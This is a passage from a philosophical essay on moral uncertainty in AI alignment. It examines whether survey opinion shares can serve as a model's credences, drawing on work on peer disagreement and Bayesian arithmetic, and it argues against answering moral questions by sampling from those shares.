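The robot still goes right. The left and right rooms score −1 and −2 under utilitarianism, but −10,000 and −1,000 under deontology, a gap large enough to outweigh the 0.99 credence in utilitarianism. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism. They object that it undermines the "democratic" motivation for consulting several theories, and that a society is unlikely to accept a robot that ignores what most people think.

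That complaint is fair when 1% of voters overrule the other 99%, but it applies less clearly to an agent's own doubt. Someone who is 1% confident that an act would be a moral catastrophe might reasonably avoid it, much as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. So whether the robot has made a mistake depends partly on whether 0.01 is a credence or a share of opinion.

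Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, use the same framework and address pluralistic alignment directly. They write that societies "(and even individuals)" judge actions by conflicting ethical theories. They mostly use credences to represent the proportions of a group that advocate each theory, so a population split evenly between two theories gives each a credence of 0.5. In a footnote, they allow the same numbers to express one individual's confidence. In a later example, an AI holiday planner learns how much weight its user, Sally, gives to carbon emissions and to good-value hotels, and the credences are hers alone.

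Szabo and Modgil's main proposal is that credences should change with the circumstances. This time the robot is in a hospital in a blockaded country, and it must choose between a store of insulin in the left room and an unconscious patient in the right. It starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. To judge the left room by utilitarianism, it has to predict how long the blockade will last, and it has too little time and computing power to do that well. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply utilitarianism's credence by a reliability figure of 0.1 for that room, which gives 0.06 against 0.4, or 0.13 and 0.87 when rescaled to add up to 1. A second rule takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability figure, which gives 0.1 against 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

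The adjusted figures can't be opinion shares, because nobody in the population has changed their mind. They are also hard to read as credences in the theories. A slow computer gives the robot reason to doubt its forecast about the blockade, and so to doubt what utilitarianism recommends, but it has no bearing on whether utilitarianism is correct. A person's confidence in a theory also doesn't depend on which room she is thinking about.

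Setting credences separately for each act can lead a robot to choose an act that all its theories rank below another, as Szabo and Modgil prove for a broad class of methods. In their example, the robot weighs two forms of utilitarianism, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Both theories score the left room higher, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3. The adjustment keeps these credences for the left room but changes those for the right room to 0.13 and 0.87. The left room then scores 2.2 and the right room 2.61, so the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined figures. They do not claim that people adjust their credences in this way or that agents ought to.

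### Proposals that only come close

Ecoffet and Lehman, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), define credence as philosophers do, as the degree of belief that an agent, or its designer, has in a moral theory. They then assume fixed credences, which might come from the designer's own beliefs or from "a survey of relevant stakeholders". The definition doesn't depend on the survey, so a designer who distrusted it could use other figures without contradicting the framework. The suggestion also leaves open what the survey would ask. If stakeholders reported how confident they are in each theory, averaging their answers (linear pooling) would at least combine credences, whereas asking each person to name one theory would give opinion shares.

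Bogosian argued in 2017 that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality, because philosophers have never settled which theory is right. According to Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki's *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), he suggested several ways to set the machine's credences, including the rate at which philosophers endorse each theory. He treated the credence as the probability that a theory is correct, and the endorsement rate as a possible estimate of it. That estimate also comes from people who study the question professionally, whereas Martinho and colleagues used commuters.

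Takeshita and colleagues turned this into a working system. They trained language models to judge actions by utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which focuses on character, and combined the three judgements by choiceworthiness. A survey of philosophers had found 32% support for consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), 31% for deontology and 37% for virtue ethics. They treated these shares as roughly equal and gave each theory the same credence. They were wary of relying directly on common-sense morality because it may be wrong. But any population's opinions may be wrong, including philosophers', so using the survey assumes that philosophers' opinions are a good guide to which theory is correct.

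### From disagreement to uncertainty

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue from disagreement to uncertainty without using shares of opinion. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, they ask whether experts or the people affected should decide the rules that an AI system follows. They observe that reasonable people differ widely over which reasons bear on a decision and how strong those reasons are, and that ethical theories differ too, and they argue that uncertainty is "the rational response" to this disagreement. They extend the argument to whether there are any objective truths about what we ought to do, whether the same truths hold for everyone, and whether anybody can discover them.

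They conclude that developers who were certain an AI's rules were correct could justify the rules by showing why. Uncertain developers can't do this, they say, and so risk exercising illegitimate authority over other people or coercing them. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to provide the missing justification by giving everyone affected a say.

Like MacAskill and colleagues' argument against very high confidence, this one supports being uncertain but doesn't specify how uncertain to be. Its premise is that reasonable people disagree, which is equally true whether 60 or 75 respondents in 100 see nothing wrong with eating factory-farmed meat. How far disagreement should move a person's credence is a separate question. The numbers do matter in a vote, but a 60–40 vote for a rule gives it only political backing. Steingrüber and Baum treat the idea that large groups find the right answer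 as a separate argument, whose assumptions real voters seldom meet.

Doubt about whether a moral question has a true answer counts against copying the survey. If someone has a credence of 0.2 that there is no fact about whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, her credences in "wrong" and "not wrong" can add up to only 0.8. The survey's 0.4 and 0.6 add up to 1, so she can't adopt both as her credences.

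## How far is a moral view's popularity evidence that it is correct?

The share of people who hold a moral view can be a good reason to change one's credence in it, even when that share is the wrong number to adopt as the credence. Someone who learns that 60 people in 100 see nothing wrong with eating factory-farmed meat may have reason to change her credence, because other people sometimes notice moral considerations that she has missed. MacAskill and colleagues mostly leave aside how much she should change it. Other philosophers have argued about this at length, and they disagree mainly about whose opinion deserves as much trust as one's own.

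### Giving everybody's moral judgement equal weight

Sarah McGrath argued in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008) that our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions do not amount to knowledge. She used a test from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, which a belief fails if someone else disagrees and the believer has no more reason to think the other person is mistaken than that she is. On a subject like climate change, a believer can appeal to what the relevant experts agree on. McGrath thinks nobody can do this in ethics, because we have no uncontroversial way to check who gets moral questions right, and moral philosophers have studied the arguments closely and still disagree.

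Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, finds two claims in this argument. He accepts some version of the first, the Equal Weight View, which says that a person should give the opinion of an epistemic peer (someone as likely as she is to be right) about the same weight as her own. He rejects the second, which he calls the Moral Peer View. It says that we should regard other people in general as our peers on moral questions.

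Together the two claims sound modest, but they can require a great deal of confidence. Sherman applied them to a 2014 Gallup poll on moral issues. Americans were most divided over abortion and doctor-assisted suicide, so anyone who weighted them all equally would more or less suspend judgement on both. But large majorities thought human cloning wrong. Sherman tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with it, and equal weight would oblige him to become highly confident of the opposite. He also suspects that most people in the world are morally opposed to gay marriage. If the dead count as peers too, the results could be worse, since the philosopher David Killoren has suggested that most of our peers and betters through history probably found slavery acceptable. (Sherman doubts that they did.)

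McGrath does not accept that slavery might be permissible on these grounds. She allows people to discount an opinion that rests entirely on fallacious arguments. King (2011) argued in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* that her key premise lacked support and was probably false. McGrath later agreed that the abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' judgement, but she asked whether anybody can name a current controversy in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias.

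Sherman thinks that the disputes over gay marriage and the equal treatment of women qualify. He claims that most people who avoid certain failings agree with him, even if few people on either side avoid them, but he doesn't claim that his side reasons better on average. To be fair to his opponents, he looks for failings that they would have to recognize as failings. The first is refusing to consider that one might be wrong, which protects any mistake from correction. Another is a bias towards familiar views. Almost everyone believes that some past moral reform was right and that most people resisted it at first, so they have to admit that this bias exists. A third is a lack of training in spotting common errors, such as noticing only evidence that fits one's existing beliefs.

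Sherman's approach would also change how to read the survey about meat. "Not wrong" is the traditional answer, and many of the 60 people who gave it probably eat meat and would have to change their habits if the other 40 were right. The opinions of the few respondents without such a stake would matter more than the overall split. But it is hard to find out what those few think. Sherman concedes in a footnote that he has only an impression that most people with the relevant training share his views, and an opponent could easily have the opposite impression.

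In *Epistemology of Disagreement and the Moral Non-Conformist*, Sherman considers a person whose moral view is unpopular. If she becomes a little less confident each time she meets a peer who disagrees, she will eventually adopt the opposing view. Yet nearly everyone now holds some moral views that were once unpopular, and those views might never have spread if their first supporters had given way. Sherman modifies this rule of lowering confidence so that the dissenter can continue cautious "experiments in living", partly because this helps society make moral progress. That is a good reason for tolerating dissenters, and perhaps for being one, but it does not make any particular dissenter's view more likely to be correct.

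### When disagreement should lower a person's confidence

The Equal Weight View is a form of conciliationism, which says that disagreement with people who are as well placed as you are should make you less confident. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, illustrates it with two friends who split a restaurant bill. When they disagreed about the sum in the past, each was right equally often. Tonight one puts down $43 and the other $49, and each should become less sure of her figure. Vavova explains that the disagreement is evidence of an error, which could be in either calculation. The same reasoning applies in ethics, where it implies only that a person may be mistaken about the moral facts, not that there are none.

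Critics object that moral disagreement is so common that conciliationism would leave us agnostic about nearly everything in ethics. Vavova replies that how much we should adjust our confidence depends on how good our evidence is that the other person is equally likely to be right. Suppose she thinks an ice jam caused a leak in her office ceiling, and all she knows about the person who disagrees is that he is human. He might never have seen snow. His opinion should perhaps make her a little less confident, but it gives her no reason to abandon her belief.

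Conciliationists usually add a rule, which Vavova calls Independence, that you may not rely on the disputed belief or your reasons for it when you judge how reliable somebody is. Otherwise you could dismiss any critic by saying that she must be wrong because you are right. But the rule also makes it harder to establish that people are your peers. If a stranger disagrees with you about almost everything in ethics, setting aside everything in dispute leaves you very little evidence that his moral judgement is any good. Vavova concludes that we needn't become less confident that pain is bad because a moral monster denies it. She thinks we may have to become agnostic about whether torture or the death penalty is ever justified, but that this is reasonable, since personal and political biases may well distort our judgement of such questions.

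An anonymous survey of what 100 people think about meat is much like the stranger in Vavova's office, because it doesn't show how good those people are at judging such questions.

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects giving equal weight to both opinions even when two people know that they are peers. Suppose they study the same evidence, and one reaches a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.2. On the Equal Weight View, both should move to 0.5. But if the evidence in fact supports 0.2, and the second person judged it correctly, Kelly finds it implausible that both should revise their views equally, as if the evidence no longer mattered. In another case, the evidence supports 0.3, but both people misread it, one reaching 0.7 and the other 0.9. On the Equal Weight View, they should settle on 0.8, and that credence would count as reasonable simply because they had learned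 of each other's opinions and averaged them.

Kelly still thinks that people should take their critics' opinions into account. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time. Each mistakenly says that it is unsound. She would be unreasonable to remain practically certain that the proof is sound, because she knows that she can make mistakes and cannot simply see that she has not made one here. On Kelly's Total Evidence View, what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and other people's opinions about it. As more peers reach their opinions independently, those opinions count for more and the original evidence for less. With enough of them, his view and the Equal Weight View give nearly the same answer.

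### What a 60–40 split supports

Kelly compares other people's beliefs to litmus paper. Litmus paper turning red is evidence of acid only because it is a reliable sign of acid, and a person's belief is likewise evidence only if it is a reliable sign of the truth. With some simplifying assumptions, we can use this to calculate what the survey supports.

Assume that exactly one of the two answers, "not wrong" and "wrong", is correct, and that before the survey each seems equally likely. Assume also that each respondent has the same probability r of giving the correct answer, whichever it is, and that the respondents are independent, so that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. If "not wrong" is correct, the probability of the survey's 100 answers is r⁶⁰(1 − r)⁴⁰. If "wrong" is correct, it is (1 − r)⁶⁰r⁴⁰. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds in favour of "not wrong":

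(r / (1 − r))²⁰.

The 40 objectors cancel out 40 of the 60 people who disagree with them, which leaves a lead of 20. If r, the chance that each respondent is right, is 0.55, the odds in favor of "not wrong" are about 55 to 1, a credence of 0.98. If r is 0.5, the respondents do no better than coin tosses and the credence stays at 0.5. If r is 0.45, the majority is probably mistaken and the credence falls to 0.02.

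The table gives the credence in "not wrong" for surveys of three sizes, all with a 60% majority for that answer.

| Respondents who say "not wrong" | Each is right 45% of the time | 50% | 50.5% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 600 of 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | almost 1 |

A credence of 0.60 appears in a different column for each survey size. It requires each respondent to be right about 55% of the time in a survey of 10, about 50.5% in a survey of 100, and about 50.05% in a survey of 1,000, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. No fixed level of reliability makes the credence equal the share in surveys of every size.

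On these assumptions, only the size of the majority's lead matters, not its share of the vote. Votes of 20 to 0, 60 to 40 and 510 to 490 all support the same credence, although the majority's shares are 1, 0.6 and 0.51.

The calculation also explains why someone might sensibly trust a crowd but not a single peer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that people are suspicious of adopting someone else's moral opinion because it means deferring to a person no better placed to judge than they are. If everyone is right 55% of the time, you are no more likely to be right if you adopt your neighbour's answer. But if 100 such people judge independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss.

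Assuming that people are equally reliable whichever answer is correct makes the survey look like stronger evidence than it is, because habit and self-interest tend to push in one direction. Suppose that, because people like meat, 55% of them would say "not wrong" even if eating it were wrong, and 65% would say so if it really were fine. A result of 60 out of 100 is then almost no evidence either way, and the credence in "not wrong" comes out at 0.49. If only 55 had said "not wrong", the majority's support would have been evidence against its own view, and the credence would be about 0.11. So a moral view's popularity is evidence for it only if the view is more popular than it would be if it were false.

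The survey can't show how reliable people are, so that would have to be found out some other way. Suppose a person is 50% confident that people are right 55% of the time on questions of this kind, and 50% confident that they are right 45% of the time. Her credence in "not wrong" stays at 0.5 whatever the survey finds, because good and bad judgement are equally likely to produce a large majority. If she is instead 80% confident that people are right 55% of the time, the 60–40 split raises her credence to 0.79, and no survey, however large or lopsided, could raise it above 0.8, her initial confidence in people's judgement.

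We could estimate the figure for weather forecasters from their track records, but nobody has track records for moral judgements. So nobody can say with any authority whether the figure for factory farming is 0.55 or 0.45, and changing it from one to the other moves the credence from 0.98 to 0.02.

### When people copy one another

All of these figures assume that the respondents made up their minds independently, which they probably did not. Kelly discusses an old argument for God's existence, which is that nearly everyone believes in God. He thinks the number of believers adds little evidence, because people mostly acquire their religion from one another or from common sources. If birth rates in a religion's home countries had been twice as high, it would have many more followers today, but the case for it would be no stronger.

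Experts copy one another too. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths (roughly, those true by the meanings of their words alone) and synthetic ones. Most of those who trained at Harvard, where the department's leading thinker rejected the distinction, rejected it too. Cohen did not believe that the students had worked this out for themselves. Kelly adds that a student who adopts a good teacher's opinion may be more likely to be right than one who thinks for herself. But once we know the teacher's opinion, the student's is not further evidence.

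Suppose the 100 respondents belong to five clubs with 20 members each, and every member repeats what the club's founder thinks about meat. Three founders say "not wrong" and two say "wrong". The survey still shows 60 to 40, but it contains only five independent opinions. If each founder has a reliability of 0.55, a lead of one founder gives odds of 0.55 to 0.45, so the credence in "not wrong" is 0.55 instead of 0.98.

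Copying also changes how much weight the arguments should get relative to the count. The philosopher whose credence in "not wrong" was 0.3 before the survey would move to 0.96 if the 100 respondents were independent and right 55% of the time. If they were five clubs, she would move only to 0.34. Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". People who wrongly assume that opinions are independent will give too much weight to the count and too little to the reasons for and against.

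People's opinions can fail to be independent even when nobody copies anybody else. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that if two people are certain to respond to the evidence in the same way, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence, even if neither has influenced the other. Most people in a survey about meat will have grown up eating it, and many will have heard the same few arguments. Real opinions are partly independent, so the right credence is somewhere between the results of the two calculations. You can't tell where from the survey, because a split of 60 to 40 looks the same however independent the opinions are.

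### The rule that returns the share

Linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of several people's credences, turns a 60–40 split into a credence of 0.60 at any sample size if it weights everyone equally and treats every respondent as certain. With 100 respondents, the 60 who answer "not wrong" each contribute a credence of 1 in that view and the other 40 each contribute 0, so the average is 0.60.

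When the peers' credences are the only evidence, the Equal Weight View amounts to linear pooling of those credences, without treating each person as certain. Under this view, the agnostic in Kelly's example, with a credence of 0.5 that God exists, and the atheist, with a credence of 0.1, should both move to 0.3. In the earlier population of 60 barely persuaded people and 40 nearly certain objectors, the average credence in "not wrong" is 0.35, which favours the minority's view. So even someone who believes that everybody's moral judgement deserves equal weight should not use the opinion share as her credence. She would need to know how confident people are, which a survey with only two options does not record.

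People do seem to take others' opinions into account when they make moral judgements. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, gave 2,159 participants two everyday dilemmas each, from a Reddit forum where readers judge who was at fault. Participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were. Some then saw what fraction of the forum agreed with them, some saw how certain each side was, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Then everyone answered again. Participants changed their verdict or became less confident in 5.3% of judgements in the control group, and in 15.9% in the group that saw only the split of opinion. Among those who saw both kinds of information, participants in the minority did so less often if their own side was at least as certain as the majority. The experiment had no answer key, so it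 can't show whether the new judgements were any better.

A credence of 0.60 would be exactly right if one of the 100 respondents were infallible about ethics, the other 99 answered by tossing a coin, and nobody had any idea who the infallible one was. The chance that she is among the 60 who answered "not wrong" would be 0.6, so the credence in "not wrong" should be 0.6 too. The same reasoning works for 10 or 1,000 respondents, and it accounts for the strange reliability figures above. The members of such a group are right on average 55% of the time if there are 10 of them, 50.5% if there are 100 and 50.05% if there are 1,000. Few people would describe public opinion on meat this way.

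Linear pooling also fails to combine the evidence that different people hold independently. Suppose each of 100 people has come across a different piece of evidence, and each piece alone supports a credence of 0.55 in "not wrong". Their average credence is 0.55, but the 100 pieces together would make "not wrong" practically certain, just as many tosses of a slightly biased coin reveal its bias. Averaging is more sensible if everyone has read the same material and judges it slightly differently, but then Kelly's objection applies, and the material itself should count for something.

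### If human attitudes decide what is right

So far the argument has assumed that a moral answer can be correct whatever people think of it. Some people deny this, and we might expect a view's popularity to be better evidence that it is correct if morality depended on human attitudes.

On the simplest view of this kind, whatever most people in a society think right is right. If the 100 respondents are the whole society, a 60–40 vote makes it certain that eating factory-farmed meat is not wrong. If they are a random sample from a large country, and every level of national support was equally likely before the survey, the chance that most people in the country think it is not wrong is about 0.98. On this view, a model that gave "not wrong" a probability of 0.6 would be far too uncertain. The minority's disagreement would not be a reason for doubt, because the majority's opinion determines what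 is right.

Another view is that each person's attitudes settle what is right for that person. On this view, eating the meat is wrong for the 40 and not wrong for the 60, and there is no further claim about whether it is wrong that applies to everyone and to which a model could assign a credence. A model that knows only that a user comes from this population should still be 60% confident that eating the meat is not wrong for her. But that is a guess about her attitudes, and it would change if she mentioned that she kept pigs as pets. It would also be of little use to her, because she knows her own attitudes better than the model does.

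A more demanding view makes right and wrong depend on what people would agree to if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. A survey of present opinion is then evidence of what people would think under those conditions. Suppose that a day inside a factory farm would change the minds of 15 of the 60 people who say "not wrong" and 2 of the 40 who say "wrong". The split would become 47 to 53, with the majority saying "wrong". If the view required near-unanimity, it might be that neither answer is correct. A careful person who takes this view should be unsure how far people's opinions would move, and in which direction. She could learn much more about that by studying people who have worked on farms than by asking another thousand people what they think now.

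### Whether moral certainty behaves like probability

Non-cognitivists hold that someone who says eating meat is wrong expresses a desire or a similar attitude instead of a belief. If they are right, it is less clear that people have credences in moral claims, and so less clear that the share of people who accept a claim could be mistaken for a credence in it.

MacAskill and colleagues explain why this is a difficulty for non-cognitivists. Moral judgements vary both in what they call certitude, which is how certain the person is, and in importance, which is how much she thinks is at stake. A person might be nearly certain that she has a weak reason to indulge a whim, and quite unsure whether she has a very strong reason to save two strangers' children at the cost of her own child's life. A belief can represent both certitude and importance, because a person can believe with more or less confidence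 that a reason is strong or weak. A desire varies only in strength, so if its strength represents importance, nothing is left to represent certitude.

Several philosophers have tried to supply what is missing. James Lenman proposes that a person who wonders whether something is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of herself, better informed for example, would disapprove of it. Her certitude is then an ordinary credence about what this improved self would want. MacAskill and colleagues object that people also doubt whether the improved self's approval would make the act right, and that the proposal leaves out this doubt. Michael Ridge adds the strength of the person's desire to do what such an adviser would approve of, compared with her other desires. But then falling in love would make her less certain of her moral views by strengthening her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues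 consider the problem surprisingly hard, but do not claim that it is insoluble.

If Lenman is right, other people's opinions can be evidence about morality for a person, but only to the extent that those people resemble her improved self. The opinions of sixty strangers who have never thought much about pigs might be little evidence of what she would want if she had thought about them more.

Experiments can help show whether certitude behaves like a probability. If you are sure that the host will serve either tea or coffee, but not both, your credences in the two should add up to 1, but you can want both very much. Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril used this difference in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism* to test whether moral judgements are more like beliefs or desires. Moral Bayesianism is their name for the view that degrees of certainty in moral judgements have the structure of probability.

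In Cohen and colleagues' main comparison, 355 people in three groups rated options in a series of dilemmas. One group rated how strongly they believed something would happen, another how much they wanted it, and the third how appropriate it would be. One of the moral dilemmas was whether a country should let in refugees from Africa or send them back. Each person rated only one of the two options, from 0 to 100. Cohen and colleagues added the average ratings of the two options and measured how far the total was from 100. The average gap was 7.0 points for beliefs, 10.8 for moral judgements and 16.6 for desires. The gap for moral judgements was significantly smaller than the gap for desires, but not significantly different from the gap for beliefs.

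This is some evidence that people's moral confidence works more like belief than like desire, though less direct than it looks. For the moral question, people were asked to what extent an act was appropriate, and they could have answered with how good the act was instead of how sure they were. MacAskill and colleagues warn against this confusion between importance and certitude. Also, different people rated the two options, so the totals describe group averages, and individual departures from 100 in opposite directions could cancel out.

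Even if moral certitude has the structure of probability, that structure only requires a person's credences that eating bacon is wrong and that it is not wrong to sum to 1. It doesn't settle whether the first should be 0.7 or 0.4, or connect either credence to how many of her neighbours eat bacon.

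## If the shares were the right credences, should a model sample from them?

The share of people who accept a moral claim is not in general the right credence in it, but the two could agree. Suppose the right credence in "not wrong" for factory-farmed meat is 0.60, the same as the share of the 100 respondents who gave that answer. The answer frequencies of a distributionally pluralistic model would then equal the right credence. The model would still need a reason to answer at random, because a credence doesn't determine how to answer. A doctor who is 60% sure that a patient has a bacterial infection doesn't choose at random whether to prescribe antibiotics.

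### Fewer right answers

Assume again that exactly one of the two answers is correct. A model that always says "not wrong" is right with probability 0.60. A model that samples is right if it says "not wrong" and that is true (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), or if it says "wrong" and that is true (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Its total probability of being right is 0.52, little better than the 0.50 of a fair coin.

If c is the credence in the likelier of two answers, a model that always gives that answer is right with probability c, and a model that samples is right with probability c² + (1 − c)². The difference, (1 − c)(2c − 1), is zero when c is 0.5 or 1. It is largest when c is 0.75, where always giving the likelier answer is right 75% of the time and sampling is right 62.5% of the time.

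Psychologists call this way of choosing probability matching. If you know a bag holds 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, and you must guess each ball's colour before drawing and replacing it, you will do best by guessing red every time. Wagner and Abend note that people tend to add randomness to their choices even when they are trying to predict something.

They apply the same reasoning to language models. For a model's answer frequencies to equal the probabilities of events, the model has to estimate those probabilities correctly and pick its answers at random in proportion to the estimates. We have assumed that the estimates are correct, but a model that aims at accuracy has no reason to pick at random. If it is 60% sure of somebody's date of birth, it should give that date every time and add that it isn't certain.

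The problem goes away if the question asks for a probability, because "60%" is the accurate reply. A model with the right credence about meat could tell all 100 askers that eating it is probably not wrong, with a probability of 0.60.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting right answers treats both mistakes as equally bad. As their default rule for acting under moral uncertainty, MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted sum that many machine ethics researchers also use. They depart from this rule where the sum is not well defined.

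Suppose that eating the meat is 1 unit better than abstaining if it is permissible, because it tastes good, and 10 units worse if it is wrong. Abstaining scores 0, and eating scores

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

The rule therefore favours abstaining, even though eating the meat is probably fine. With these stakes, it favours eating only if a person's credence in "not wrong" is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

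The table compares three ways of answering 100 askers, assuming that each of them does what the model's answer implies.

| How the model answers | Chance that an answer is right | Total expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Always "not wrong" | 0.60 | −340 |
| Samples 60–40 | 0.52 | −204 |
| Always "wrong" | 0.40 | 0 |

The order of the three reverses between the columns, with sampling in the middle both times. Its expected result is a weighted average of the other two, so it can never beat the better one, and it matches it only when the two are equally good. They would tie here if eating the meat, when wrong, were 1.5 units worse than not eating it. At 1 unit worse, everyone should eat it, but the sampling model would still tell 40 askers not to, because it splits its answers 60–40 whatever the stakes are.

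A model can be both accurate and cautious. It can tell a user that eating the meat is probably not wrong and also advise her to skip it, much as a person might think a lump is probably harmless and still see a doctor.

Sampling also rules out compromise. A 2022 paper by a research fellow at the Happier Lives Institute discusses a standard case in which someone has a credence of 0.51 in one theory and 0.49 in another. On the first theory, option A scores 10, B scores 9 and C scores −10. On the second, A scores −10, B scores 9 and C scores 10. The expected scores are 0.2 for A, 9 for B and −0.2 for C, so B is clearly the sensible choice. An agent that sampled a theory by credence and took the option that scored highest on it would always choose A or C, and would average almost 0.

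### When an unlikely theory decides everything

The best-known objection to expected choiceworthiness is fanaticism, in which an unlikely theory dominates the sum, as it did for the firefighting robot. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even unintentionally, is as bad as killing a human. Someone who gave this theory a credence of one in a thousand might have to stop driving.

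Szabo and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Whatever theories an agent starts with, you can add others that settle the choice on their own, however small you require their combined credence to be.

Szabo and colleagues propose two rules that limit this. The first is a trimmed average, in which the agent discards the lowest and highest scores for an act, up to a fixed amount of credence at each end, and averages the rest. With a limit of 0.1, the robot ignores the theory in which it has a credence of 0.01 and goes to the room where it can expect to save more lives. The second rule ranks an act by its median score, weighted by credence. No theory with a credence below 0.5 can dominate this ranking, but a theory with a credence above 0.5 always determines it, whatever the stakes. They admit that this may be a serious drawback, and they lean towards moderate trimming.

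In the meat example, a limit of 0.1 doesn't change the answer, which is to abstain, because the view that eating meat is wrong has a credence of 0.4 and stays in the average. The median rule favours eating it, since "not wrong" has more than half the credence, and so does the trimmed average once the limit reaches 0.4. But fanaticism looks absurd when it rests on a remote possibility, and a credence of 0.4 is not remote. Most people would take a 40% chance of doing something seriously wrong into account.

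Newberry and Ord's second objection is that there is no widely accepted method for comparing the stakes of different moral theories. The sum that gave −3.4 assumed that the 1 and the 10 lay on a common scale. One way to avoid that assumption is to score each theory's best option 1 and its worst 0, which treats their stakes as equal. Eating then has an expected score of 0.60 and abstaining 0.40, so the advice changes from abstaining to eating. A model that sampled would have an expected score of 0.52, the same as for accuracy.

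The rules lead to different answers about what the askers should do, but under each rule all 100 would get the same answer. Szabo and colleagues' robot chooses at random only in a variation where two theories have equal credence and exactly opposite scores.

### What each asker hears

Wagner and Abend's main objection to sampling is that in each conversation the model states one of the population's opinions with full confidence and leaves out the others. If it sampled from the survey of beliefs about the Earth's shape, about one asker in ten would hear that the Earth is flat, and might also hear that everyone else has been brainwashed. Wagner and Abend stress that the objection holds even if every opinion is legitimate, because sampling still hides the variety it is supposed to represent.

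Two friends who ask the sampling model about meat will get opposite answers with probability 0.48, and neither answer would show that the model could have given the other. We have granted that 0.60 is the right credence, but an asker could learn that the model holds it only by asking repeatedly and counting the replies.

A developer could add a notice that each answer is drawn at random with odds of 60 to 40. That would be honest, but an asker who knows the odds learns nothing more about meat from the answer itself.

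### Simulations and monocultures

A model should match the spread of human opinion when it stands in for a population. If a pollster surveys 100 simulated respondents, a model that answers "not wrong" 100 times has failed, however likely that answer is to be correct. The arguments about accuracy and stakes don't apply, because the simulated respondents aren't giving moral advice. Wagner and Abend likewise accept that a model should follow the frequencies of human writing when its task is to continue a text, such as a story.

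Even a simulation doesn't require sampling from the model in simple cases. The model could state the proportions, and an ordinary program could draw from them. Wagner and Abend recommend stating the probabilities when a task calls for a random choice, such as picking a number. They concede that this becomes impractical for long outputs like stories, since nobody could list every possible story with its probability.

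Another argument for matching is that a model that may talk to millions of people could be dangerous if it gave them all the same answer. Wagner and Abend discuss "mode collapse", the loss of variety that researchers have observed in models after training on instructions and human feedback, and suggest that it may be the best result if the task is to predict the correct answer. But even if mode collapse makes each answer as good as possible, it may not be best for a society that hears all of them.

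Over thousands of rolls of a die, a gambler who always takes the better bet will almost certainly come out ahead, because her good and bad luck cancel out. The Happier Lives Institute fellow points out that moral uncertainty doesn't work like this, because a theory that is right about one choice is right about every choice of exactly the same type. If eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, a model that always says "not wrong" misleads everyone who asks. A model that samples misleads either 40% or 60% of them, depending on which answer is correct.

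So the sampling model misleads more people on average, 48% against 40%, but it can never mislead them all. Whether that is a good trade depends on how quickly the harm grows with the number misled. Suppose the harm equals the square of the fraction of askers who get the wrong answer, and the model tells a fraction p of them "not wrong". The expected harm is

0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p².

This has the same form as the average penalty for a reported probability under squared error, and it is lowest when p = 0.6. The harm is then 0.24, compared with 0.40 when the model tells everyone "not wrong". On this assumption, the best mix gives each answer in proportion to its credence.

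This is probably the best argument for sampling when people ask a model for moral advice. It isn't obvious why the harm should grow with the square of the number misled, though a mistake plausibly does more damage when nobody is left to notice it. If the harm grows only in proportion to that number, the best p is 1. The benefit also goes to society as a whole, while each asker gets an answer that is less likely to be right. And the calculation compares only confident answers. A model that told everyone "probably not wrong, about 60%" would leave nobody certain of something false and would give everyone a reason to keep arguing.

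### What people are owed when they disagree

The remaining argument for matching is fairness. If the model draws a response at random from the survey, each of the 100 respondents has a 1 in 100 chance that hers is the one drawn. If the model always gives the majority's answer, the 40 objectors have no chance. Newberry and Ord describe the same advantage in proportional chances voting, where an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. This protects minorities from a majority that would otherwise win every time.

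*Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) compares two bodies of work that help to explain why the share of people who hold a moral view might matter apart from any credence in it. Moral uncertainty theory is about what an individual should do when she is unsure which moral view is correct. Public reason liberalism, a school of political philosophy, is about how a government should treat people whose reasonable moral views conflict. Its central principle is that a government may use its power only in ways that it can justify to every reasonable person. Defenders of the principle argue, among other things, that imposing a law which some people reasonably reject is disrespectful or authoritarian and undermines trust and political community.

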